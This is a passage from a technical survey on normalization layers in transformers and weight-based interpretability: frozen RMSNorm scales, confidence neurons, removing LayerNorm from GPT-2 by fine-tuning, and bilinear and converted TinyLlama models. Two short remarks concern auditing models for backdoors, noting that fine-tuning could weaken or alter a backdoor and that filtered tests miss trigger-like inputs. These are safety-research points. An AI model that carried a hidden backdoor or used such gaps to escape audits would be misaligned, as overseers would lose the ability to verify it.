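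The claim is literally false because RMSNorm isn't a polynomial. It is nearly true for a stack of bilinear layers without biases, where a tensor network can represent everything except the final division. It is false for a transformer with attention, because the square roots at the source positions remain. Query-key normalization also divides a vector by its length, and Riggs says it is not a tensor network, so it is hard to see why RMSNorm should count as one.

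In a looser sense, every transformer is a tensor. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes the operator T of Atad and colleagues as a fourth-order tensor that covers the whole model, including normalization. But T changes with every input, so calling RMSNorm a tensor in this sense does not show whether researchers can analyze it from the weights.

The published work of Riggs and Dooms does not depend on the claim. Both are senior authors of the paper by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, which omits per-token RMSNorm from its language model to keep the model bilinear. The model normalizes only once, before the unembedding, by dividing every vector in the sequence by the scale of the first. Because of the causal mask, that first vector depends only on the first token. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so the divisor can take at most 4,096 values, and it rescales all the logits in a text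 by the same factor.

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) also avoided a separate scale for each input in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. Their image classifier divides by an average norm over a batch of training images. After training, this average is a constant, which they multiply into a neighboring matrix.

### Frozen scales

Most interpretability researchers treat the normalization scale as a constant. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, lists several studies from 2023 and 2024 that do this. Fixing the scales is a much smaller simplification than freezing attention, because there are far fewer of them. For a text of 512 tokens, a model with 12 blocks and 12 heads per block has 12,800 scales but about 18.9 million attention weights.

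Researchers can freeze the scale in two ways. Ameisen and colleagues recorded it separately at each token, so every prompt has its own frozen model. Researchers can also use one average scale for all tokens and inputs. Folding this average into the weights gives a single polynomial that approximates the model on every input. In the earlier example, (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 5) have scales of 2.89 and 4.08, which average 3.48. With this average, the layer returns 0.99 for both inputs, but the true values are 1.44 and 0.72.

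Using an average seemed reasonable because the scale varies little in practice. Heimersheim cites earlier observations that it stays similar across inputs, except at the first token and at end-of-text markers, where it tends to be much larger. Researchers can give those positions a separate constant.

A small error in the scale matters more in a polynomial model than in a linear one because it grows with the degree. If every true scale is 5% above its frozen value, the frozen output is 5% too large for a linear map, 10% for a bilinear layer and 28% for bilinear attention. Errors also build up over layers, and simply freezing every scale in GPT-2 at an average breaks the model.

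A nearly constant scale also doesn't mean that the scale would stay constant if a researcher edited the residual stream. For a small change dx, and with ε omitted, the output of RMSNorm changes by

(dx − x(x·dx)/(x·x)) / s

A frozen scale gives dx/s, which leaves out the subtracted term. If dx is perpendicular to x, that term is zero and the frozen scale gives the correct slope. If dx is parallel to x, the true change is zero, so the entire predicted change is error. For example, raising every entry of (3, 4, 5) by 10% does not change the normalized product x₁x₂, but a frozen scale predicts a rise of 21%.

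In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the residual vector x, so freezing the normalization scale works well for small random edits. It works less well for removing one of the model's own components. The residual vector is the sum of the components' outputs, so a large output often points partly along x, and removing an entire component is not a small edit. When Baroni and colleagues measured the direct effect of individual heads on GPT-2 Small's logits, frozen scales gave errors averaging about half the size of the true effects.

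### LayerNorm as the only nonlinearity

Freezing the scale also assumes that the model doesn't use the division to compute anything important. Heimersheim cites Winsor (2022), who showed in toy models that LayerNorm can serve as a network's only nonlinearity.

A small example shows how this is possible. Let a and b each be 1 or −1, and suppose the network has to detect whether they differ. No linear function of a and b can do this. Now let a linear layer write the vector

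(a + b, −a − b, 1, −1)

The vector's mean is always zero and its variance is ((a + b)² + 1)/2. After LayerNorm, the third entry is 1.41 if the inputs differ and 0.63 if they are equal, so a threshold of 1 separates the two cases. The third entry was 1 for every input before normalization, so all its information about a and b comes from the scale. With a frozen average scale, the third entry would be the same for all inputs, and no threshold on it could separate the two cases.

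The first entry behaves like the output of an activation function. For any number u = a + b, LayerNorm turns this entry into √2·u/√(1 + u²), an S-shaped curve that is nearly linear around zero and levels off at both ends. When u is 0.1, 1 and 10, the entry becomes 0.14, 1.00 and 1.41.

A bilinear model needs this less, because a bilinear layer can directly compute the product ab, which is −1 if the inputs differ and 1 if they are equal. Training could still produce a model that uses both methods.

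### Confidence neurons

Baroni and colleagues credit Stolfo and colleagues (2024) with proposing that large language models may use the scale of the final normalization to control how certain their predictions are. This is possible because the scale divides all logits equally. A larger scale brings the logits closer together and makes the probabilities more even, without changing which token is most likely.

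A confidence neuron can shrink every logit by writing in a direction that the unembedding matrix ignores or nearly ignores. Its output adds almost nothing to any logit directly, but it lengthens the residual vector, so normalization divides every entry by a larger number. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and an unembedding that multiplies the first two entries of the normalized vector by 10 and ignores the third. A neuron that writes only to the third entry has the following effect.

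| Residual vector | Scale | Logits | Probability of the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 2.89 | 10.4 and 13.9 | 97% |
| (3, 4, 5) | 4.08 | 7.3 and 9.8 | 92% |
| (3, 4, 20) | 11.90 | 2.5 and 3.4 | 70% |

Neurons can also raise confidence. If another component has already written 5 to the third entry, a neuron that writes −5 restores the 97%.

Training rewards this kind of adjustment because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the second token is correct 80% of the time in a certain context. Assigning it 97% probability gives an average loss of 0.73, while assigning it 80% gives 0.50.

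An analysis that freezes the scale gives this neuron an effect of exactly zero, because the unembedding maps everything it writes to zero. Ranking neurons by their direct contributions to the logits would put it last, even though it can lower the top probability from 97% to 70%. The mechanism depends entirely on the division, and Baroni and colleagues found GPT-2's confidence neurons inactive in models without LayerNorm.

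It is possible to analyze such a neuron without freezing the scale. If the final residual vector has d entries and is h without the neuron, and the neuron adds a·v, where a is its activation and v its output vector, then with RMSNorm the squared scale changes by

(2a(v·h) + a²(v·v)) / d

The first term shows whether the neuron reinforces or opposes what other components have written, and the second always increases the scale. Neither term contains a square root when written in terms of h and a. But calculating them from the weights alone requires h and a as functions of the tokens, and earlier normalizations in the attention layers have already put square roots into both.

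## Removing layer normalization from GPT-2 by fine-tuning

Freezing the normalization scales of a trained model causes errors because the model learned its weights with the division in place. Researchers can avoid this by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) until it works with constant scales. They can then remove the normalization by merging the constants into neighboring weights. The first experiments used GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The altered models are not polynomials, because they still have softmax attention and standard feed-forward layers, but they show how much a trained language model depends on the division.

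### The first removal

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and 25 layer normalizations. In 2024, Heimersheim removed all of them by fine-tuning on about 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. This took about two hours on one GPU.

Freezing every scale at once broke the model so badly that fine-tuning could not repair it. The loss either overflowed or stayed far above 20, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8.

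Freezing the scales one at a time worked. According to the 2024 blog post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, the loss typically jumped from 3.0 to about 3.5 after a scale was frozen and came back down within 10 to 100 training steps. A normalization that is still active cancels any change in the length of its input, so it corrects part of the error from the frozen ones before it. Freezing all the scales at once removes these corrections before the weights have adapted.

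One run fell between these extremes. It froze all 24 normalizations inside the blocks at the same step, but kept the final normalization for longer and used separate constants for unusual tokens. The model still worked, but its loss never fell below 3.1.

In the best of five published runs, GPT-2 small without layer normalization reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText. This was lower than the original model's 3.095 only because the altered model had been trained on this kind of text, so Heimersheim also fine-tuned an ordinary GPT-2 small for the same number of steps. This control reached 2.966. On the Pile, a more varied collection that includes code and legal documents, the altered model had a loss of 2.900 and the control 2.850.

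Heimersheim estimates that a loss penalty of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters at the same training compute. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage from four options, the model without layer normalization scored 29.5% and the control scored 30.0%. Guessing gives 25%, so this test could hardly have revealed any damage.

### The procedure for larger models

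In July 2025, Baroni and colleagues extended the method to every size of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 48 blocks and 1.5 billion parameters. They process about half a million tokens per step and proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune for 20 to 50 steps with every normalization active.
2. Replace the scale before each feed-forward layer with a constant, one block at a time from first to last, with 2 to 4 steps between replacements.
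3. Do the same for the normalization that feeds the queries and keys. The values normally share this normalization, so the procedure first splits it into two copies.
4. Do the same for the values, with longer gaps of 3 to 6 steps.
5. Replace the scale of the final normalization.
6. Continue training until the loss recovers.

GPT-2 small needs 37 replacements, made between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run. GPT-2 XL needs 145, the last at step 722 of 800.

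The removal order comes from trial and error. Heimersheim found that the feed-forward normalizations were the easiest to remove and those for the values were the hardest. The values are probably hardest because a wrong scale in them changes the head's output by the same factor, whereas one in the queries or keys only makes attention too sharp or too even, and the output is still a weighted average of the values.

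The final normalization is removed last because it keeps correcting errors in length from the earlier removals. In one of Heimersheim's runs that removed it first, the loss rose very high and was still 3.138 after 400 steps.

The larger models needed two further changes, and one of them was to how the average scales are measured. Heimersheim measured them once, on 16 prompts, before fine-tuning. But the scales drift as the weights change, so a constant measured at the start can be out of date when the procedure reaches its layer. Baroni and colleagues instead keep a running average of each scale during training. They first tried averaging over only the current small batch, but an unrepresentative batch could give a bad constant and destabilize the run.

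The second change deals with the first token of each text, whose residual vector can be nearly ten times as long as the others. Suppose the first token has a scale of 10 and the other 511 tokens have a scale of 1. The average scale is 1.02, which is almost right for the other tokens but leaves the first token's vector 9.8 times as long as it should be. Heimersheim gave first tokens and end-of-text markers their own constant, then gradually removed this exception. When Baroni and colleagues removed it at the end of a run, the loss almost always rose and did not recover.

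Baroni and colleagues report that the unmodified method worked on GPT-2 small and medium, but that gradients exploded in the large and XL models. They therefore added an auxiliary loss, a second quantity that training reduces. This loss is the squared difference between the scale at the first position and the scales at the other positions, measured at the final normalization. As training makes these scales more alike, one constant comes to fit every position.

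Even with both changes, some runs failed, most often while the researchers were removing the normalizations for the values. Sometimes the gradients grew over several steps before a run failed, while other runs collapsed in a single step. Baroni and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between the frozen constant and the actual scale. They used larger batches, tuned the learning rate and restarted from saved checkpoints.

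The data required grew much more slowly than model size. GPT-2 small used about 157 million tokens, while XL, which has roughly 12 times as many parameters, used about 413 million. Computing time rose from 1.5 to 26 GPU-hours.

### Loss after removal

The table compares the models without layer normalization to controls that were fine-tuned for the same number of steps but kept it. The filtered Pile leaves out texts with tokens absent from OpenWebText.

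| Model | OpenWebText, control | OpenWebText, altered | Filtered Pile, original | Filtered Pile, control | Filtered Pile, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The figures for the original models are inferred. Baroni and colleagues print increases of 0.086, 0.096, 0.081 and 0.025 next to the controls' losses on the filtered Pile. These increases are larger than the differences from the controls, but they make sense as differences from the original models. In a separate test on 1,000 texts, the altered XL model was 0.026 worse than the original, which supports this reading.

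On OpenWebText, removing normalization raised the loss by 0.014 to 0.067 relative to the control, or about 1% to 7% in perplexity. The increase was largest for the smallest model but did not shrink steadily with model size. On the filtered Pile, the large model's loss was 0.081 higher than the original's but only 0.009 higher than its control's. Most of that 0.081 increase therefore came from fine-tuning on OpenWebText rather than from removing normalization.

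More training doesn't seem to close the gap. In Heimersheim's experiments with a constant learning rate, an altered model was 0.025 behind its control after 1,000 steps. Another run reached 3.010 after 2,450 steps, 0.032 behind a control trained for 2,000 steps, but it also removed the normalizations more slowly, so the comparison isn't clean. Baroni and colleagues also describe the gap as small but consistent.

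### Failures on rare tokens

On the unfiltered Pile, the altered XL model had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for the control. Three of the 10,000 texts caused almost all of the increase, and the median loss was close to the original model's. The average loss per token in those three texts must have been around 400,000, and the loss reached 5 million on single tokens.

In each text, the problem began where a line break was followed by a form feed, a tab or another line break. OpenWebText did not contain these tokens or combinations, so fine-tuning never exposed the model to them. In one text, the loss rose to 54 at a form feed, returned to ordinary levels, and later climbed into the thousands.

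The final normalization would have prevented losses of this size. In GPT-2 XL, it scales every residual vector to a length of at most 40 before applying the gain, which limits how far apart two logits can be. Without it, the residual vector and the logits can grow without limit.

The filtered Pile excludes these failures by design. It drops every text that contains a tab or the single token for a double line break, which probably removes much of the Pile's computer code. It therefore tests the models on text similar to their fine-tuning data. This is a serious gap for safety work, where researchers want to know how models behave on unusual inputs such as backdoor triggers.

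A different removal procedure avoided the blow-up. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, phase out the normalizations together instead of one at a time. Without the gain and bias, each RMSNorm becomes

g · x/s + (1 − g) · c·x

where s is the true scale, c is a constant, and g is a gate that falls smoothly from 1 to 0 during training. The LayerNorm version for GPT-2 also subtracts the mean. Since the change is gradual, no single step disturbs the model very much. Heimersheim had suggested a gradual transition in 2024 but only briefly explored it.

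Kanavalau and colleagues fine-tuned two sets of GPT-2 models, one with every normalization removed and one with only the final normalization kept. The table shows the losses on the unfiltered Pile.

| Model | Control | One at a time, all removed | Gate, final one kept | Gate, all removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.851 | 2.885 | 2.838 | 2.833 |
| Medium | 2.575 | 2.658 | 2.594 | 2.625 |
| Large | 2.623 | 2.750 | 2.786 | 2.654 |
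| XL | 2.467 | 130.2 | 2.530 | 2.650 |

With the gate, the fully altered XL model was 0.18 worse than the control on the unfiltered Pile but only 0.02 worse on the filtered version. The model therefore remains weaker on unfamiliar text, even without extreme failures. Unless the final normalization is kept, the architecture does not rule out extreme failures on other inputs.

### Direct logit attribution becomes exact

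Direct logit attribution measures how much one component, such as an attention head, contributes directly to a token's logit. A researcher divides the vector that the component adds to the residual stream by the scale recorded at the final layer normalization, then takes the dot product with the token's unembedding vector. The contributions of all components add up to the logit, apart from constant terms. But a component's contribution does not correctly predict how the logit would change if the component were removed, because removing it also changes the scale.

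Suppose the final residual vector is (3, 4, 0), a head wrote the 3, and a token's logit is 10 times the second normalized entry. The head wrote nothing to that entry, so direct logit attribution assigns the head a contribution of zero. But removing the head leaves (0, 4, 0), which lowers the normalization scale from 2.89 to 2.31 and raises the logit from 13.9 to 17.3. The head's direct effect was therefore to lower the logit by about 3.5.

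Baroni and colleagues found that this error averaged about half the size of the true effects for the attention heads of the original GPT-2 small. It was 58% in the control and 0% in the model without layer normalization. That model's logits are a linear function of the final residual vector, so the error has to be zero, and the result mainly confirms that the removal was complete.

The same linearity makes it possible to prove that a prediction is stable. Suppose token y has a higher logit than token t, with unembedding vectors u_y and u_t. If each entry of the final residual vector changes by at most ε, the gap between the two logits can shrink by at most

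ε · ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For example, take the residual vector (3, 1) and the unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The logits are 3 and 1, so the gap is 2. The sum is also 2, so no change smaller than 1 per entry can reverse the order.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses this test on a variant of GPT-2 small without normalization, and proves that on 1,280 prompts, changing each entry by up to 0.01 cannot alter the choice between a single and a double closing quotation mark. But the proof covers a specially built circuit in which a short program replaces the attention head's learned pattern, so it does not apply to the trained model as a whole.

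### Attribution patching does not improve

Activation patching tests what a component does by copying its activation from a run on a prompt that leads to the right answer into a run on a prompt that does not. The test measures how much of the right answer this restores. Each component needs a separate run.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the model's slopes. If a is an activation in the second run, a′ is the same activation in the first, and f is the measured output, the estimate is

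f(a′) − f(a) ≈ ∇f(a)·(a′ − a)

LayerNorm seemed a likely cause of errors in this method. Its derivative along the residual vector is zero, so the estimate can miss a large change in that direction. Baroni and colleagues tested this with 480 prompts that name two people and require the model to work out which one receives something. They patched the residual stream before each block, where the method is known to perform badly.

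Removing LayerNorm did not improve the estimates. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so the estimates were slightly worse, if anything. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the main errors come from the other nonlinear steps, the attention softmax and the feed-forward layers, but the experiment does not separate the effects of these two.

This result is weak evidence about whether replacing those steps with polynomials would make exact analysis possible, because attribution patching is a linear approximation and fails on polynomials too. For f(a) = a², moving from 1 to 3 changes the output by 8, but the slope at 1 predicts a change of 4. A researcher with the polynomial's coefficients could calculate the change exactly.

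### The first token and attention sinks

In the original GPT-2 medium, a single layer increases the length of the first token's residual vector from about 500 to 3,600. In the fine-tuned model, the length stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, similar to that of other tokens. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues observed the same change in runs without it. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* also reports this change for GPT-2 small.

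Researchers have linked these long vectors to attention sinks, heads that direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of its content. Baroni and colleagues found that 55.3% of heads in the original GPT-2 medium gave the first token at least 30% of their attention, compared with 45.3% in the altered model. Most sinks remained after the unusual length disappeared, so the length cannot be their only cause. Baroni and colleagues made this comparison with the original model, not the control, so fine-tuning itself may account for part of the decline.

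### Overconfidence

The models without layer normalization are overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predicted probabilities fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and lower entropy means more confident predictions. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034.

Baroni and colleagues print the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, with a confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.020. The printed value lies outside the interval, so it should almost certainly be 0.019, which is also close to GPT-2 XL's error of 0.022. The calibration error therefore rose by a factor of about 1.8, not the 18 that the printed value implies.

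This is partly because confidence neurons, which act on all logits through the final normalization, no longer work. Baroni and colleagues tested the three strongest in GPT-2 medium by replacing their activations with averages. This lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1% in the original model, but it changed neither in the model without layer normalization.

The neurons' weights barely changed, however. A researcher who searched the weights for confidence neurons would find the same ones in both models, although they have no function in the model without layer normalization. Analyzing a neuron from its weights therefore has to include the operations that come after it.

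Losing these neurons does not fully explain the difference between the models. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three in the fine-tuned control for GPT-2 small, its entropy matched that of the altered model, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

Kanavalau and colleagues propose a second cause. If the final normalization is active, lengthening the last residual vector does not change the logits, so training has no reason to do it. Without the normalization, lengthening the vector multiplies all the logits by the same factor. If z are the logits, p the probabilities and y the correct token, the loss then changes at the rate

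Σₖ pₖzₖ − z_y

When the correct token has the highest logit, training can reduce the loss by scaling up the logits. For example, with logits of 2 and 0 and the first token correct, the loss is 0.127. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.018 without changing the ranking of the tokens.

The argument covers only tokens that the model already ranks first. If the second-ranked token is correct, doubling the logits raises the loss from 2.13 to 4.02. In a well-calibrated model, the decreases and increases in loss cancel on average, so larger logits do not help. But Kanavalau and colleagues did see logits grow rapidly in small models trained without a final normalization. They largely stopped this growth with an auxiliary loss that held the scale of the last residual vector near a fixed target. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues only makes scales similar across positions, so it would not prevent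 them all from growing together.

Overconfidence was much weaker in GPT-2 XL. In the test on 1,000 texts, the altered model had an entropy of 2.381, compared with 2.358 for the control and 2.396 for the original, so it was slightly less confident than the control. Its calibration error was 0.025, against 0.022 for the other two.

### Findings about the altered and original models

Heimersheim aims to give researchers a model almost as capable as GPT-2 but easier to study, since GPT-2 itself matters mainly as an example of how language models work. Heimersheim does not expect the altered model to work exactly like the original. Heimersheim leaves open whether to remove normalization from production models before interpreting them, because the answer depends on how similar the internal mechanisms are.

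Heimersheim also argues that, because the model adapts so easily, freezing the scales in ordinary models probably doesn't hide much important behavior. That inference is weak because the fine-tuning shows only that a model can learn to do without the division, and the original may still use it. For example, the confidence neurons work in the original but stop working after layer normalization is removed, so the correct finding that they do nothing in the altered model would be false for the original.

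The difference matters most when someone wants to check a particular model, such as for a backdoor. Hundreds of steps of fine-tuning on ordinary text could weaken the backdoor or change how it works, and any proof about the altered weights would apply only to the altered model. A developer could avoid this problem by deploying the altered model, but Heimersheim considers that unlikely for production models because a loss increase of 0.05 is significant for them.

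### Newer models

GPT-2 differs from current language models, most of which use RMSNorm and SwiGLU layers and have far more than 1.5 billion parameters. Baroni and colleagues began work on the later Pythia models but ran out of time. In the 2025 version of their paper, they concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modeling. In the ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they limit the conclusion to the models they tested. Their conference slides list as open questions whether the method works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, what causes overconfidence, and why some runs failed.

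No published work appears to use fine-tuning to remove normalization from a pretrained model of the Llama, Qwen or Gemma type. The nearest evidence comes from smaller or different models.

Somani replaced the softmax in a model the size of GPT-2 small with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and can give exact zeros, and used an activation function made of two straight lines. Removing all 25 normalizations from this model took 5,000 fine-tuning steps and raised its loss on OpenWebText from 3.1969 to 3.2056. This increase of 0.0087 is much smaller than the increase for standard GPT-2 small, but the baseline did not get the extra 5,000 steps. It might have improved with them, so removing normalization could have raised the loss by more than 0.0087.

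Kanavalau and colleagues also tested an architecture closer to current models, with RMSNorm, SwiGLU layers and rotary position embeddings. They trained models of 1 million to 30 million parameters on simple children's stories and phased out the normalizations during the original training. Removing all but the final one raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and removing all of them raised it by 0.8% to 1.8%. The 30-million-parameter model generated text up to 18% faster without its internal normalizations. *DaMN* (Ryabykin, Zhelavskaya and colleagues, 2026) deletes normalization layers from vision models, partly to make them faster, and measures the savings in time and energy.

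Models trained without normalization from the start can fare much worse. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, trained models with tanh, an S-shaped function, in place of normalization. Two of six small Llama-style models failed to learn at all, while none of the GPT-2-style models did. In a follow-up test, all three runs succeeded when a feed-forward layer with GELU activation replaced SwiGLU. Verma suspects that SwiGLU's multiplication makes activations so large that the tanh becomes almost flat. These models started from random weights, so the result does not show that fine-tuning would fail on a trained Llama model.

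## Training or converting bilinear models without normalization

Researchers have removed normalization from GPT-2 by fine-tuning it, but GPT-2 has no bilinear layers. Some bilinear models have been trained without normalization, but these are all small, and none is a deep transformer. Bilinear layers also amplify long vectors more than GPT-2's layers do, which could make normalization harder to remove. Recent methods for training large models without normalization mostly replace it with another nonlinear function, which also blocks exact analysis.

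### Small models trained without normalization

In 2024, Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer language model on about 2 billion tokens of simple children's stories. The model has a bilinear feed-forward layer, eight softmax attention heads and 22 million parameters. They left out normalization because it made no difference to the validation loss, though they describe their tests of the architecture as superficial and do not report the losses.

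Pearce and colleagues see this as further evidence that normalization helps with training but that the trained model does not need it. The result is stronger for this model, which also trained well without normalization. But the model has only one block, so its residual vector has little chance to grow.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a language model, which is a harder test. The model has two layers of bilinear attention, no feed-forward layers and 2.9 million parameters, and its only normalization is a single division before the unembedding. Training used about 3.9 billion tokens and took five hours on one GPU. They multiplied the attention patterns by 0.35 and clipped the gradients, which limits the size of each training step. Both probably helped keep training stable. They used the model to study how its function changed during training. They did not compare its loss with that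 of a standard transformer, so it is unknown how much, if at all, this design raises the loss.

### A scale averaged over the batch

Dooms and colleagues kept a form of normalization during training that disappears afterwards. Their main model classifies photographs of house numbers with three bilinear layers and no attention. It works as follows:

1. During training, each normalization computes one average norm c for a whole batch of images and divides every vector in the batch by it.
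2. After training, the model uses a stored average, so c is the same number for every input.
3. Since L(x/c) ⊙ R(x/c) = (Lx ⊙ Rx)/c², dividing the output matrix D by c² gives the same result without any normalization. If the layer's input includes a constant 1 for the biases, one instead divides the columns of L and R that multiply x by c.

The third step fails for a per-token scale s(x). Folding the scale into the weights would require a fixed matrix M with Mx = x/s(x) for every x. Doubling x doubles the left side but leaves the right side unchanged, so no such matrix exists.

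In the earlier example, the vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 5) have mean squares of 8.33 and 16.67, so RMSNorm turns the product x₁x₂ into 1.44 for the first and 0.72 for the second. If these two vectors were the whole batch, dividing by the average mean square of 12.5 would give 0.96 for both. A model trained with the batch average already uses the same divisor for both vectors, so folding that average into the weights doesn't change what it computes.

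The table compares the accuracy of bilinear classifiers with that of ReLU networks.

| Layers | Bilinear | ReLU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 points |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 points |

A linear model reaches only 23%, so the bilinear layers contribute most of the accuracy. The gap between the bilinear and ReLU models doesn't grow with depth, at least up to four layers. But the comparison is between activation functions, so it doesn't show whether a batch average works as well as a separate scale for each input.

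A batch average also controls only the typical length of the vectors. An unusually long vector stays unusually long, and the next bilinear layer's output grows with the square of that length. This could be a problem in language models. In GPT-2, the first token's vector can be nearly ten times as long as the others, which would make a bilinear layer's output for that token about a hundred times as large. A model trained with a batch average might learn not to produce such vectors, but Dooms and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

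### Why bilinear layers may be a harder case

Riggs objected in 2026 that the GPT-2 results might not hold for current architectures. GPT-2's feed-forward layers apply one matrix before the activation function, while bilinear and SwiGLU layers multiply the outputs of two matrices, so they have no global Lipschitz constant.

A function has a global Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input. A ReLU layer has such a constant because its slopes are bounded, but the simplest bilinear function, x², does not. Moving x from 1 to 1.1 changes x² by 0.21, while moving it from 100 to 100.1 changes it by 20.01.

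Stated this way, the objection also applies to softmax attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant either. Suppose a head with query q attends to two positions, one whose key and value are both r and another whose key and value are both −r. The output is r·tanh(qr), whose slope at q = 0 is r², which is unbounded. GPT-2 without normalization therefore has no global Lipschitz constant, yet it still works on ordinary text.

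The more important difference is how fast the output grows. A softmax head's output grows at most in proportion to its longest input vector, and the same is roughly true of GPT-2's feed-forward layers. A comment under *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* gives the rule for a bilinear layer without biases as Bilinear(ax) = a²Bilinear(x), so doubling the input quadruples the output. In a plain stack, doubling the input multiplies the output by 16 after two layers, 256 after three and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ after six. An input that is 5% too long makes the output of six layers 23 times too large.

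Residual connections reduce this effect for ordinary inputs. The table shows a single number passing through six layers in two models. Each layer adds a tenth of the ReLU of its input in one model and a tenth of the square of its input in the other.

| Starting value | After six ReLU layers | After six quadratic layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |

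The two models behave similarly for a starting value of 1, but a starting value of 10 makes the quadratic model's output extremely large. Normalization prevents this by giving every layer an input of about the same length, which bounds a bilinear layer's output and slopes. GPT-2 XL without normalization had losses in the millions on a few rare tokens, even though its layers' outputs grow only linearly with their inputs. A deep bilinear model could fail much worse on unfamiliar text while performing normally on its training data.

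The evidence on whether this prevents training is mixed. The two-layer attention model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained even though its highest-degree terms contain 25 copies of the input, so that doubling the embeddings multiplies those terms by about 34 million. The small SwiGLU models of Kanavalau and colleagues did nearly as well without normalization as with it, but some of Verma's failed to learn without it, apparently because of SwiGLU. Nobody has tested the objection on a large bilinear model.

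### Converting SwiGLU layers into bilinear ones

A bilinear model doesn't have to start from random weights. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* states that obtaining bilinear feed-forward layers requires training from scratch, but Pearce and colleagues had already converted a pretrained model. Their method uses the Swish function inside SwiGLU, which has a parameter β:

Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(βz) = z / (1 + e^(−βz))

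Most SwiGLU models use β = 1, where Swish maps inputs of 2 and −2 to 1.76 and −0.24. With β = 0.1, the outputs are 1.10 and −0.90. At β = 0, the sigmoid is always ½, so Swish is z/2 and the outputs are 1 and −1. The layer is then exactly bilinear, and its output matrix can absorb the factor of ½.

Pearce and colleagues applied this to TinyLlama-1.1B, a 22-layer model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. In their first experiment, they either set β to zero immediately or lowered it gradually over 105 million tokens of fine-tuning. Both versions reached the same loss. In GPT-2, by contrast, changing normalization in every layer at once damaged the model irreparably.

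The table gives the validation losses from that experiment on FineWeb.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original TinyLlama | 2.559 |
| Bilinear, 105 million tokens | 2.450 |
| Bilinear, 500 million tokens | 2.354 |
| Control that kept SwiGLU, 105 million tokens | 2.294 |

The bilinear versions beat the original only because TinyLlama was pretrained on different text. After equal training, the bilinear model's loss was 0.156 higher than the control's. The gap shrank to 0.060 when the bilinear model trained for longer, by which time the control's loss had already leveled off.

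In the later study, Pearce and colleagues lowered β to zero over the first 120 million tokens and then fine-tuned for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a control with the same amount of fine-tuning, and the gap was still shrinking. This is about a 5% increase in perplexity, similar to the increase from removing layer normalization in GPT-2 small. The 400 million tokens of additional training were about 0.013% of TinyLlama's pretraining, so converting a model takes far less compute than training a bilinear one from scratch. They tried only one schedule and one model, so the increase could be quite different with other schedules or models.

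Converting a model to a bilinear one, like removing normalization, produces a different model from the original. Pearce and colleagues warn that the conversion may change the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, and they recommend using the bilinear version as well as studying it.

### Combining the changes in one model

The converted TinyLlama still has 45 RMSNorms and 704 softmax attention heads. No published work appears to have combined gate conversion with normalization removal or with a polynomial replacement for softmax. The table shows how close existing models come to combining these changes.

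| Model | Feed-forward layers | Attention | Normalization after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer language model, Pearce and colleagues | bilinear | softmax | none |
| Image classifier, Dooms and colleagues | bilinear | none | constants folded into weights |
| Two-layer language model, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues | none | bilinear | one division before the unembedding |
| 500-million-parameter model, Riggs | bilinear | bilinear | RMSNorm, including on queries and keys |
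| Converted TinyLlama, Pearce and colleagues | bilinear | softmax | RMSNorm |

The encrypted models of Zimerman and colleagues are fully polynomial, but their degree is far too high for exact analysis from weights. There is still no transformer, even at small scale, that uses low-degree polynomials in both its attention and feed-forward layers and has no per-token normalization.

The losses in performance from converting the gate and from removing normalization may not add up. Converting the gate could make normalization harder to remove, because SwiGLU nearly shuts off a hidden unit when the gate's input is very negative, while a bilinear layer lets the product grow whether that input is positive or negative. But SwiGLU's output also grows quadratically when the gate's input is large and positive, so the difference might be modest.

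### Dynamic Tanh and its successors

Much larger models have trained without normalization since 2025, but by a method that is less useful for exact analysis. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced each normalization with Dynamic Tanh:

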